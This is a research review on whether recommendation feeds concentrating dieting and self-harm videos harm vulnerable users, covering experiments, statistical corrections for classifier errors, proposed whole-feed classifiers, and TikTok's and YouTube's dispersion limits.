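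Researchers could adapt the method by having bots replay the donated histories of people with and without eating disorders, then watch every new video for the same length of time. If the bots' feeds quickly became similar, the difference between real users' feeds would depend mostly on what those users kept doing. If the bots' feeds stayed different, the recommender would still be relying on past behavior. Amnesty International's automated test was similar, but its accounts replayed the history of a researcher posing as a teenager.

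A platform could run a cleaner experiment by randomly choosing some of its users, no longer counting the time they spend on dieting videos as evidence of interest, and comparing their exposure shares with everyone else's. If the group with eating disorders still received four times as many dieting videos, watch time could not be the main cause.

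## Does accumulated exposure cause harm?

Even if watch time explains why people with eating disorders receive so many dieting videos, that wouldn't show that the videos harm them. To test for harm, researchers have to change what people see and measure how they feel afterwards, or at least follow them over time. They have often done this with exposures of a few minutes, but rarely with the long runs of videos that a feed delivers.

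### A few minutes of videos

Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch one of two compilations of TikTok videos, each seven to eight minutes long. One mostly promoted eating disorders, with about a minute of fitness and diet advice. The other showed subjects such as nature, cooking and animals. Before and after watching, the women rated their satisfaction with their bodies on a nine-point scale and answered questions about how much they had adopted society's ideals of appearance.

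| | Eating disorder videos | Neutral videos |
|---|---|---|
| Body satisfaction, before → after | 4.10 → 3.66 | 4.39 → 4.22 |
| Appearance ideals, before → after | 68.9 → 70.8 | 67.2 → 66.8 |

Satisfaction fell by 0.27 points more in the first group than in the second. This is about a sixth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary, and the gap in appearance ideals was about the same size. Both effects are small, but random assignment makes it likely that the videos caused them. (The women may also have guessed what the second round of questions was for.)

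TikTok prohibits most of what the first group watched, so the experiment is mainly evidence about harm when moderation fails. Its sample also may not represent the most vulnerable women. Of the 838 people who agreed to take part, 555 gave responses too incomplete to use, and most of them quit during questionnaires about their bodies and eating, before seeing any video.

Other experiments used images that platforms would normally permit. In *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults* (2023), Castellanos Silva and Steins showed 226 people Instagram images for three minutes. Body dissatisfaction rose among those who saw conventional beauty ideals and fell among those who saw a range of bodies.

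*Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes* describes two randomised studies that give more direct evidence on how repetition can change what seems normal. For 15 minutes, 186 women did a memory task with photographs of women who were of normal weight or whom the researchers had digitally made thinner or heavier. Those who saw the thinner versions then judged other people's bodies and their own as larger than the other participants did, and were less satisfied with their size. Seeing a series of these photographs shifted people's judgement even though none of them included a claim about what is normal.

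### Weeks of exposure

Most longer studies don't use random assignment. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. People who had seen self-harm posts on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second. The researchers controlled for earlier self-harm, so the result isn't explained just by people who already harmed themselves seeing more of these posts. But worsening mood could have led some people both to linger on such posts before the first survey and to harm themselves afterward.

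According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, participants knew the study was partly about suicide, so it may have attracted people who were especially concerned about the subject. The survey also took place before Instagram announced in February 2019 that it would remove graphic images of self-harm. Like the TikTok experiment, the study is weak evidence about content that platforms still allow.

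Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks (2026) followed 62 women with anorexia or bulimia and 81 women without an eating disorder for a week. After each session on social media, the women reported what they had seen and how they felt. They were less happy and more dissatisfied with their bodies after seeing images that idealised thin or toned bodies, but they didn't report more restrictive eating on days when they saw more of these images. The analysis compared each woman with herself, so lasting differences between women can't explain the result. A passing low mood could still explain it if the mood made a woman both feel worse and look at more of these images.

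Experiments that alter real feeds can avoid this problem. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In one, filtering reduced the average number of offensive posts that users viewed from 0.085 to 0.004, and their behaviour hardly changed. But the researchers didn't measure well-being, and most users saw so few offensive posts even without filtering that little exposure could accumulate.

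*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) is more informative about dose. After a three-day baseline, the researchers moved hostile political posts down some people's feeds and up other people's for a week, which changed how participants felt about their political opponents. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) reports that raising exposure to such posts also increased negative emotions. So changing how much of one kind of content a feed contains can affect people within a week, at least in politics. There appears to be no comparable experiment on dieting or self-harm content.

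### Does the hundredth video add anything?

To test accumulation properly, researchers would have to show people different numbers of videos from the same pool, for example ten, fifty or a hundred. None of these studies did that. The nearest evidence is a meta-analysis, *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, which found that experiments using more film clips produced stronger negative moods. But those experiments used different films, and the ones with more clips also tended to last longer.

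Blackburn and Hogg's survey data also can't show whether accumulated exposure causes harm. Scores for eating disorder symptoms averaged 14.8 among women who used TikTok for up to an hour a day and 19.1 among those who used it for more than three hours. Chance could easily explain this difference (p = 0.31), and total time on TikTok is a poor measure of time spent watching dieting videos.

People can also get used to what they see. In *It's all in the past* (Czekóová, Shaw and colleagues, 2015), 294 people rated 120 photographs, and in one of the sequences, emotional pictures became less arousing as the task went on. Other research cited in the paper found that runs of unpleasant pictures provoked stronger reactions over time. The hundredth dieting video does less harm than the tenth if such videos follow the first pattern, and more if they follow the second.

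There is reasonably good evidence that brief exposure can make people feel worse, but weak evidence that accumulated exposure makes the effect disproportionately worse.

### Rearranging the same items

Czekóová and colleagues tested the effect of order by showing four groups the same photographs, each in a different kind of sequence. The preceding picture affected ratings, but not consistently. In one sequence, people found a neutral picture less pleasant after an unpleasant one, as if the bad feeling had carried over. In another, they found it more pleasant, apparently because of the contrast. Some of these effects faded during the task. The researchers measured reactions to each picture, but not how people felt after the task.

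At least one experiment has rearranged real feeds. In *SILC*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce the cost of delivering short videos and tested whether users would mind a different order. Forty-four people used their own TikTok accounts for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a browser extension shuffled each batch of about 30 recommended videos. Participants rated their engagement at 4.92 out of 7 on average in both sessions.

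This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter for harm. The researchers didn't ask about mood or body image, and a feed that upsets people can engage them just as much. Shuffling a batch also leaves its contents unchanged, so a batch mostly about dieting would stay that way.

Supportive posts might also weaken the effect of harmful ones. *Impact on women's body satisfaction of exposure to postpartum imagery* comes closest to testing this. Women who had recently given birth saw 15 images of other mothers' bodies, accompanied by 0, 5 or 15 images about health after childbirth. Body satisfaction didn't change in any group. Since the body images alone didn't measurably lower satisfaction, the study couldn't show whether the health images would have reduced any harm.

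Many people see idealised bodies mixed with content promoting acceptance of one's body. In the diary study by Schönhals and colleagues, women with eating disorders saw both in 31.5% of their sessions, compared with 12.4% for the other women. But there is almost no direct evidence that the order of a real feed causes harm.

### Why the same feed can affect people differently

Valkenburg and Peter's influential Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model (2013) attributes people's different responses to the same media to their disposition (such as temperament or existing beliefs), stage of development, and social surroundings. In the model, these factors influence both what people choose to watch and how strongly they react to it. Any longer-term effect results from their thoughts, emotions or physical arousal while watching. A girl who already dislikes her body might watch more dieting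 videos than her friend and also compare herself more with the people in them.

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, tested whether effects differ this much. The researchers asked 63 teenagers aged 14 and 15, up to six times a day for a week, how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, happiness was unrelated to passive use, meaning looking at posts without interacting with anyone. But 46% of the teenagers tended to feel better after passive use, 10% felt worse, and 44% showed little or no difference. Chance would not readily explain this variation between teenagers.

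The 10% who felt worse were only about six teenagers, so that percentage could easily be quite different in a larger group. Beyens and colleagues recorded the use of platforms such as WhatsApp and Instagram, but not what the teenagers saw there. Feeling happy may also sometimes have led to social media use rather than resulted from it. The study is good evidence that an average near zero can hide associations in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that a particular kind of feed harms anyone.

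Schönhals and colleagues did measure content, and found that self-esteem fell further in women with eating disorders than in the other women after they saw images idealising thinness. Most of the other harmful associations appeared in both groups. Age may also matter. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, a survey of 3,549 people, the odds of reporting having self-harmed because of self-harm or suicide-related content were about four times as high for young people as for adults.

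Susceptibility can also change from day to day. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, a survey of more than 5,000 people, 52.8% said the impact of self-harm content depended on their emotions at the time. People can't always tell what caused their mood, but this result is a good reason not to treat vulnerability as a fixed trait.

### When distress comes first

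Some direct evidence supports the possibility, raised by Meta's researchers, that people who are already struggling watch more of this material. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, describes an experiment by Strickland and colleagues in which people with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with videos about restrictive eating at the nine-week follow-up.

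This doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction. In Slater's 2007 reinforcing spirals model, people select media that fit their existing attitudes or identity, and the media then strengthen those attitudes and influence what they select next. A recommendation feed does part of the selecting, so the spiral can continue without the user looking for anything.

A simple example shows how a spiral can magnify small differences in susceptibility. Suppose a bad week raises a teenager's distress by 1 point. Each point of distress adds 5 percentage points to the dieting share of her feed, and each of those percentage points adds 0.1 points of distress. The first point therefore leads to another 0.5, which leads to another 0.25, and so on:

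1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

Half of the total comes from the bad week and half from the feed. For a second teenager, for whom each percentage point added 0.16 points of distress, the total would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, and the feed would account for four-fifths of it. This teenager is only 60% more sensitive to the videos than the first but ends up two and a half times as distressed. In reality, friends, school or boredom would probably interrupt the spiral, and distress would fade.

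Spirals also make surveys harder to interpret. Controlling for earlier distress helps researchers avoid mistaking its effects for those of the feed, but it may also remove from their estimate some of the harm that the feed did before the study began.

### The dispute over averages

The average effect of media exposure on body dissatisfaction is small, which gives sceptics a strong case. *Correlates and Impact of a Thin Ideal Expression From Chinese Social Media* summarises two meta-analyses from 2013. Ferguson's covered more than 200 studies and found an average correlation of 0.07 between media exposure and women's body dissatisfaction, so exposure accounted for about half of one percent of the differences in dissatisfaction between women. Hausenblas and colleagues examined experiments that measured people before and after they saw idealised images. Dissatisfaction rose by an average of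 0.03 standard deviations, which is almost nothing. If these images seriously harmed most viewers, so many studies should have found a larger effect.

But both meta-analyses found larger effects in people one would expect to be vulnerable. The correlation was 0.26 among women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies. In the experiments, dissatisfaction rose by 0.34 standard deviations in groups at risk of an eating disorder and fell by 0.03 in general samples. An overall average of 0.03 is about what we would see if 16% of participants were at risk:

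0.16 × 0.34 + 0.84 × (−0.03) ≈ 0.03

A recommender doesn't distribute dieting videos evenly. If the at-risk 16% received 4.4 times as many per person as everyone else, as people with eating disorders did in the TikTok data, they would account for about 46% of views. The average effect weighted by views would then be about 0.14, more than four times the average over people. The sceptics may well be right about most people, but an average over people is a poor measure of the effect of a system that sends the most videos to those who respond to them.

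The figure of 0.34 calls for some caution because it measures a change from before to after. Even the women who watched neutral videos in Blackburn and Hogg's experiment became less satisfied with their bodies, possibly because answering the same questions twice drew attention to them. The repeated questions could affect at-risk women more than others. Both meta-analyses predate TikTok, so neither shows what months of a personalised feed would do.

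### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers already have most of the tools they would need to test whether accumulated exposure causes harm. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) used a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 people kept it for at least a week. Other tools give researchers more control over what people see. *Yourfeed* (2022) is an artificial feed in which researchers can choose the items and their order, and the system in *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) places researchers' own posts inside Reddit's interface without publishing them. Artificial feeds make small effects easier to detect, but people may behave differently in them than they normally would, and few would use one for weeks.

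A convincing study could recruit adults whose real feeds already contain many permitted dieting videos, and measure their eating disorder symptoms before changing anything. It would then randomly assign them to one of four feeds for several weeks:

- their usual feed
- the same feed with half of the dieting videos removed at random
- the same feed with nine-tenths removed at random
- the same feed with every dieting video kept but spread evenly through the day

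Unrelated videos would replace the ones removed. Because the removal is random, the remaining dieting videos would be of the same kind in every group. Nobody would receive more of them than usual. The extension would have to keep adjusting the feed, since the recommender would change its suggestions based on what people watched. Participants would report their mood and body image several times a day and their eating behaviour each evening, with a follow-up some months later.

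Removing half of the videos would prevent half of the harm if harm is proportional to their number, but 75% of it if harm grows with the square of their number. Comparing the usual feed with the one that spreads the videos out would test whether clustering matters. Comparing people with different levels of symptoms would show who is most affected.

The study should recruit many people with symptoms. A common rule is that each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. Suppose the harm is 0.34 standard deviations for one person in ten and zero for everyone else, so the average is 0.034. A study of the general public would need about 13,800 people per group, but one that recruited only susceptible people would need about 140. Testing whether the two kinds of people differ, or detecting a smaller effect of clustering, would take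 more people.

The hardest part of the experiment would be controlling what participants watch on their phones. A browser extension can't change the feed in TikTok's mobile app, so people assigned to see fewer dieting videos could still see the usual number in the app. TikTok could change the feed in both the browser and the app.

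## How can a whole feed or trajectory be classified?

A platform has to recognise that someone's feed contains too many dieting videos before it can remove half of them. A feed classifier scores a stretch of someone's trajectory, and the score can depend on how often a theme appears, in what order and over how long. Its designers have to decide how long the stretch should be, what to measure in it, how to turn the measurements into a verdict, and what makes a verdict correct. Researchers have made reasonable progress on the first three of these decisions but not on the last.

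### How much of the feed to look at

The shortest useful unit to classify is probably a sliding window, such as the last 50 videos, which the platform updates at every swipe so it can react within minutes. A session, from opening the app to leaving it, is closer to an experience a person would recognise and could describe. A period of weeks suits harms that build slowly, such as a change in what a user considers a normal body.

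A feed's classification can depend on the unit of time over which exposure is measured. Suppose someone watches 100 videos a day and one night sees 60 dieting videos in a row, 30 before midnight and 30 after. The exposure share for dieting is 30% on each day, but 100% for the session if it consisted of only those 60 videos. A rule that flags any share above 40% would flag the session but neither day.

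One test account in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* shows the same problem over a longer period. In October 2025, the researchers' detector flagged about 4% of the videos shown to the account as potentially harmful. On 6 December, the account browsed the comments under more than 50 such videos, without liking or posting anything. The flagged share was 32% that day and 51% the next, and it stayed above 41% until 10 December before falling to 12–13%. The share averaged about 33% over that week. If the rest of December had stayed at October's level, the monthly average would be about 11%.

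A sensible window length depends on the harm. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (2026) predicts depressive symptoms from phone and wearable data, and pairs each weekly questionnaire with data from the preceding seven days. A feed study with weekly mood questionnaires could pair each one with the preceding week's feed. An eating disorder that takes months to develop would need a longer window.

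A platform could also use several windows at once, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose dieting videos make up 10% of a feed and arrive at random. A block of 20 videos has about a 1.1% chance of containing six or more dieting videos. Someone who watches 1,400 videos a week gets through 70 blocks, and the chance that at least one contains six or more is about 55%. A rule that flagged anyone with such a block during the week would flag most people with feeds like this, even though the videos clustered only by chance.

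Data donation also leaves gaps in what researchers can classify. TikTok's records list every video a person saw and when, but *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) could recover the content of only about 70% of the videos in each person's history. If 10% of the recovered videos are about dieting, the true exposure share could be from 7% to 37%, depending on what was in the rest. The missing videos may not be typical, because videos that TikTok has removed are probably harder to recover.

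### What to measure

Exposure share is the obvious first measure, but it ignores the order of the videos. The table compares two feeds of 200 videos, each with 60 about dieting.

| Measure | Three in every ten, never adjacent | All 60 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure share | 30% | 30% |
| Longest run | 1 | 60 |
| Highest share in any 50 consecutive videos | 30% | 100% |

Even a short run of videos on one topic can suggest that their order isn't random. If 10% of videos are about dieting and they arrive at random, the chance of four in a row somewhere in 200 videos is under 2%. But labelling errors break up runs. If a classifier detects 80% of dieting videos, it has only an 11% chance of detecting all ten in a run of ten, but a 68% chance of detecting at least eight. Requiring at least eight out of ten is therefore more reliable than requiring all ten.

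Another measure, concentration, shows how narrow a feed is without identifying the main topic, so a feed full of cooking can score as high as one full of dieting. One version squares each topic's share and adds the results. Ten equal topics give 0.10, while one topic at 55% and nine at 5% each give 0.325, about the same as three equal topics.

Drift towards more severe content is easy to confuse with growth of the whole theme. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) separately tracked how much of a feed matched the user's interests, how much of that concerned a polarising topic, and which side of the topic the videos took. The same approach would work for dieting. Suppose dieting videos grow from 10% to 40% of a feed, and one in ten of them is still extreme. Extreme videos rise from 1% to 4% of the feed, but only because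 the recommender has shown more dieting videos overall. Drift towards severity would mean a rise in the share of dieting videos that are extreme.

Audits often report the time to the first harmful item, a measure that depends heavily on false alarms. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, only 29% of the engaged accounts' sessions had no video labelled potentially harmful among the first ten. By the fortieth video, nearly every session had included one, whichever script the account followed. But a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless videos would flag at least one video in 70% of 40-video sessions that contained nothing harmful.

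Another option is to measure how far a feed departs from a baseline. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* divides the share of a user's recommendations that have a given content warning by the share in their history, then subtracts 1. Sad videos made up 4.9% of the history and 13% of the recommendations for Amnesty International's accounts, which gives a score of about 165%. The measure can exaggerate small numbers, since going from one video in 200 to four is a 300% increase. It can also miss a saturated feed, because someone whose history and recommendations are both 60% dieting videos scores zero.

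A platform could instead compare the feed with those of other people the same age, or with that of a blank account. This would catch the saturated feed, but it would also flag anyone with an unusual hobby. The baseline would need regular updates too, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that audit results often hold only briefly.

### Correcting for mislabelled videos

Most of these measures depend on item labels, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of dieting videos (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 3% of other videos (its false-positive rate). If p is the true exposure share, the share it flags is

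q = 0.80p + 0.03(1 − p) = 0.03 + 0.77p

A true share of 10% appears as 10.7%, and a true share of 3% appears as 5.3%. The first figure is nearly right only because the missed videos and the false alarms almost cancel out. The second is far too high, and the two feeds look much more alike than they are. Rearranging the equation recovers the true share:

p = (q − 0.03) ÷ 0.77

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978.

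Chance adds more uncertainty. If the true share is 10%, a sample of 200 videos estimates it to within about 5.6 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 1,400 videos to within about 2.1. If someone watches 200 videos a day, one day is too short to distinguish 10% reliably from 3%, but a week would be enough if the videos were independent.

Videos in a feed usually aren't independent, because similar ones tend to appear together. Suppose they arrive in batches of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each batch. A standard formula gives 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, which means the sample is only as informative as an independent sample 4.8 times smaller. The margins of error grow by the square root of 4.8, to about ±12 and ±4.6 points. Labelling errors can cluster too, since a classifier that misreads one of a creator's videos may misread the others.

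*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the same correction to study reviews of scientific papers and had a similar problem with comparisons that came from the same paper. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times, with new error rates each time, to see how much the result varied. A feed study could resample whole sessions.

The correction works only if the error rates are right for the feed in question. If the false-positive rate in the example were really 5%, a reading of 10.7% would mean a true share of 7.6%. Dobi and colleagues explain that false positives matter most when a category is rare. If 0.1% of views break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. They recommend measuring error rates on videos drawn the same way as the main sample. At Pinterest, most false positives are material close to what the rule prohibits.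 Much of this material might be worth counting in a feed classifier anyway.

Two audits show how much the correction can matter. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* reports that 6.11% of the videos in its main sample were potentially harmful, which is the number its detector flagged divided by the number collected. On a test set that was half harmful videos, the detector recognised 92% of them and wrongly flagged 3.43% of the others. If the same rates applied to real feeds, the true figure would be

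(0.0611 − 0.0343) ÷ (0.92 − 0.0343) ≈ 3.0%

and more than half of the flagged videos would be harmless.

But the detector's measured error rates probably don't apply to every feed. The 3.43% false-alarm rate comes from only six mistakes among about 175 harmless videos. The paper also reports no harmful videos among 8,551 collected in the apps' Youth Mode. If the same detector judged those, a 3.43% error rate would have produced about 290 false alarms. So the detector probably makes more mistakes on some kinds of harmless video than on others, and no single correction would suit every feed. Small differences, such as 3.70% on Kwai against 2.65% on Douyin, are therefore hard to interpret. Labelling errors are less likely to explain a much larger change, such as the drop from 14.64% to 2.90% in one account's feed after a Chinese crackdown in September 2025.

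The labeller in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* found every mental health video in its validation sample, but only 63% of the videos it flagged were about mental health. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of 100 videos in which it flagged 19, 12 of them correctly, which would mean it wrongly flagged about 8% of the videos on other topics. Correcting for this error rate lowers the share of mental health videos from 45% to about 40% for the engaged accounts, and from 11–13% to roughly 3–6% for the avoidant accounts. The correction strengthens the evidence that watch time matters, because the engaged accounts' share becomes about nine times the avoidant accounts' share, up from about four times. But it further weakens the claim that one search has a lasting effect. The corrected figures are very rough because they are based on so few errors.

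Applying one set of error rates to two different groups is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that grade other models' answers, and found that a shared correction could reverse which of two models looked better. Something similar could happen with feeds. Suppose dieting videos make up 10% of two people's feeds, but one of them watches a lot of gym videos, so the classifier wrongly flags 6% of that person's other videos instead of 3%. After the standard correction, the gym enthusiast's dieting share looks like 13.5%. The teenagers in Meta's study who felt bad about their bodies also saw different posts from the rest, so an automated version of that study would need to check its error rates in each group.

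Some classifiers are too weak for the formula to correct their estimates. Fiedler shows that estimates become unstable as the denominator, 0.77 in the example, gets smaller. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automated checks on AI agents, describes the extreme case, in which a detector flags nothing and the formula cannot give a usable estimate. Meta's tools would be close to that case, since they missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts in its study.

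Even a good correction corrects only the total. It doesn't identify which videos are mislabeled, so it can't fix the longest run of harmful items or the time to the first one.

### Turning measurements into a verdict

The simplest feed classifier is a threshold. It might flag a week in which dieting videos made up more than 25% of the feed and, at least once, eight out of ten videos in a row. A platform can explain such a rule to a user, and a regulator can check it. But the rule detects only patterns that someone thought to write down, and few people would think of a feed that keeps alternating between recovery and weight loss.

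A sequence model could learn to predict a label for a whole trajectory from a numerical description of each video, in order, along with the time and the user's response. It would need many labelled trajectories, and it would learn any pattern that helped to predict the label, whether or not that pattern was harmful.

A platform could instead give a language model descriptions of all the videos together. The model might detect that half of a user's recovery videos mention calories, even if nobody had written a rule to check for this. At 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per description, a day of 200 videos would take 30,000 tokens and a week of 1,400 would take 210,000. The platform could probably do this more easily for a sample of users than for everyone.

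Researchers already use language models to judge whole lists, though for other purposes. In *Agentic Waterfall* (2026), several recommenders each suggest five items to the same simulated user at set points. A language model, given the user's history, personality and current goal, compares the lists without knowing which system made which. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) asks a model which of two lists better suits a user's history. Both approaches judge how well a list suits the user, so they might well approve of a feed full of dieting videos for somebody who watches a lot of them. Using them to detect manipulation would require a different question and evidence that the model could answer it.

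One quick check would be to shuffle the feed and classify it again. If the classification never changed, it would not depend on order, and a simple count might work nearly as well as the model.

### What makes a verdict correct

A classifier trained on labeled examples learns to predict whatever the labels measure. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) describes a language model that Netflix trains to evaluate recommendations for individual users. Its labels come from what people engaged with, so it learns to predict engagement. A feed classifier trained the same way would presumably classify most feeds that keep people watching as acceptable.

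Clinicians could read whole trajectories and mark the ones that worry them. This would be expensive, but clinicians understand context better than general annotators do. Researchers could check whether the clinicians agree with one another, but agreement wouldn't prove them right, because there is so little evidence about the effects of accumulated exposure.

One way to classify a feed is to survey the people who watched it. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used a questionnaire to sort TikTok users by how likely they were to be addicted, then tried to predict the groups from their usage. Its classifier identified 64% of the users in the highly likely addicted group, but according to the paper, false positives may rule out practical use. The classifier also labels users rather than feeds, which raises the separate question of whether a platform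 should make such judgements at all.

Meta's Instagram study combined teenagers' survey answers with hand-coded posts, which is most of what a survey-based feed classifier would need. But a model trained on that data would learn any differences between the two groups' feeds, whatever caused them. If unhappy teenagers watch more recovery videos, the model might treat those videos as a warning sign.

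The same risk applies to the shortcut of labeling only the users and letting the model infer which videos matter. *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026) scores each video this way, using only labels for whether the user has depression, and treats the scores as exploratory.

Later outcomes, such as symptoms three months on, would be more convincing. If 2% of people developed a serious problem in that time, researchers would have to follow 10,000 people to observe 200 cases. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* calls such a long-term study infeasible, because showing minors harmful videos would be unethical and monitoring them for that long raises problems of privacy and consent. A study that only follows people through feeds they already have would avoid the first objection but not the second.

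Even a model that predicted outcomes well might only be recognising people who were already becoming ill. The platform needs to know whether a person would be better off with a different feed. Experiments that remove videos at random could provide labels for this by showing which kinds of feed people benefit most from changing.

### What existing systems do

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, propose a Content Depth Score for videos and extend it to lists. A video gets a level from 0, for content that mainly evokes emotion or amusement, to 6, for content that builds a general model or principle. Dividing by 6 gives a score g between 0 and 1. The score for a list of K videos is

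((w1·g1^β + … + wK·gK^β) ÷ (w1 + … + wK))^(1/β)

where each w is a weight for the video's position. With β = 1 and equal weights, this is an ordinary average. As β increases, the best videos count for more, until only the highest score matters.

The same formula could combine severity scores. Suppose two lists each contain 20 videos. In the first, two videos have the maximum severity of 1 and the rest have 0. In the second, twelve have a severity of one-sixth and the rest have 0. Both lists average 0.10, but with β = 2, the first scores 0.32 and the second 0.13. β therefore determines whether a few severe videos count for more than many mild ones. Whatever the value of β, the formula doesn't account for how videos affect one another.

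To validate the scores, five people from computer science and psychology rated a sample of videos. The researchers chose the language model that agreed with them best overall and used it to score about 150,000 videos. Lists from 13 recommenders had average scores of 0.067 to 0.076 on the full dataset, hardly above the 0.066 expected from random choice. Videos without a usable transcript counted as zero, so all these figures could be too low. The scores measure depth, not harm, and the validation doesn't show whether people who watched shallower lists fared worse.

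Most of the other systems also begin with single items:

| Source | How it judges a list or feed | Basis for its labels or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Averages the scores of single videos | Human ratings of single videos |
| *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* | Counts flagged videos by day or month | Human labels for single videos |
| *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* | Tracks the flagged share by day and the time to the first harmful video | One person's labels for 100 videos |
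| Pecher and colleagues | Compares shares of labelled videos over time | Human labels for 350 videos |
| *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* | Compares recommendations with the user's history | Community warnings on films and fan fiction |
| *Agentic Waterfall* | A language model compares whole lists | Goals of simulated users |

All of these except *Agentic Waterfall* score or label items separately and then add, average or compare the results. This is enough to measure repetition, and some also track change over days. But no published whole-feed classifier appears to have been validated against what later happened to viewers.

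### How a feed classifier can go wrong

A feed that reflects a deep interest can be as concentrated as a rabbit hole. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts interested in flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. TikTok personalised feeds much more strongly for cooking than for the polarising topics, except US politics. A classifier that measured only concentration would therefore tend to flag cooking feeds before conspiracy-theory feeds.

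Suppose 1% of users are in a harmful rabbit hole and 10% have a harmless deep interest. If a classifier flags 90% of the first group, half of the second, and nobody else, only about 15% of the people it flags have a harmful feed. Counting only certain themes would help, because the classifier would no longer flag people with a deep interest in cooking. It would still flag a student dietitian, and the platform might have to ask the student whether they were happy with the feed.

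Categories also change over time as creators find new ways to talk about a subject, sometimes to avoid moderation. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, about 11% of the harmful videos examined by hand disguised their subject with irony, euphemism or positive language, and 23% added distractions such as irrelevant slogans or visual effects. If such tactics reduced the sensitivity in the earlier example from 0.80 to 0.50, a true dieting share of 10% would appear as 7.7%, which the old correction would turn into 6.1%. The platform would seem to have cut exposure by about 40%, even though only the classifier had got worse. To catch this error, it would need to keep checking fresh samples by hand.

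Some categories may never have clear boundaries. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (Xue, Nishimine and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,492 short videos recommended to children and teenagers and found that the harmful material included ordinary content that provoked anxiety. Reviewers could easily disagree about which ordinary videos belong in that category, and a platform that wanted to report fewer harmful videos could define it narrowly.

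A platform could also improve its numbers by padding the feed. Suppose someone watches 200 videos for 20 seconds each, and 60 of them are about dieting, for an exposure share of 30%. If the platform adds 100 dull videos that the person skips after two seconds, the share falls to 20%, although the person still watches all 60 dieting videos. Measured by watch time, the share falls only from 30% to 29%. Reporting watch time and the absolute number of dieting videos would expose the padding. Inserting a cat video after every third dieting video would be harder to judge. It would keep the longest run at three or below, but nobody has shown that the viewer would be better off.

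## What have platforms changed, and has it worked?

TikTok and YouTube both use forms of dispersion, which means spacing out or limiting videos of one category so they don't cluster. Dispersion can lower the share of videos someone sees from that category without removing any from the platform. Both companies have outlined their rules but haven't described how much the rules changed anyone's feed.

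### TikTok's limits on repeated themes

In December 2021, TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos on themes such as extreme dieting or sadness. Grover and Wang later explained that the system looks for repeated themes among the videos eligible for someone's feed and replaces some of the repeats with videos on other topics. By then the system also covered sexually suggestive videos, and TikTok was limiting how often it recommended recovery and educational content. The company had updated the system more than 15 times in a year and extended it to more languages.

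TikTok still described such limits in *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025). They also appear in its 2025 risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that the assessment lists dispersion of borderline extreme dieting and fitness content, nudity and sexual activity, and mental health narratives.

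None of these descriptions specifies how many similar videos trigger a replacement, how many stay in the feed, or how accurately TikTok detects the themes. Suppose TikTok prepares 20 videos at a time, eight of them about dieting, and its rule allows only one. If the classifier detects all eight, the exposure share falls from 40% to 5%. If it detects only four, TikTok replaces three of those and five dieting videos remain, a share of 25%.

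TikTok's description of its rule fits a limit of either one or four dieting videos in every 20. Even with a perfect classifier, someone who watches 400 videos a day would see 20 about dieting under the first limit and 80 under the second.

### YouTube's limits for teenagers

YouTube began limiting repeated recommendations to teenagers in November 2023, first in the United States and later worldwide. The limits covered videos that compare physical features and idealise some types, videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, and videos of social aggression, such as intimidation or fights without physical contact.

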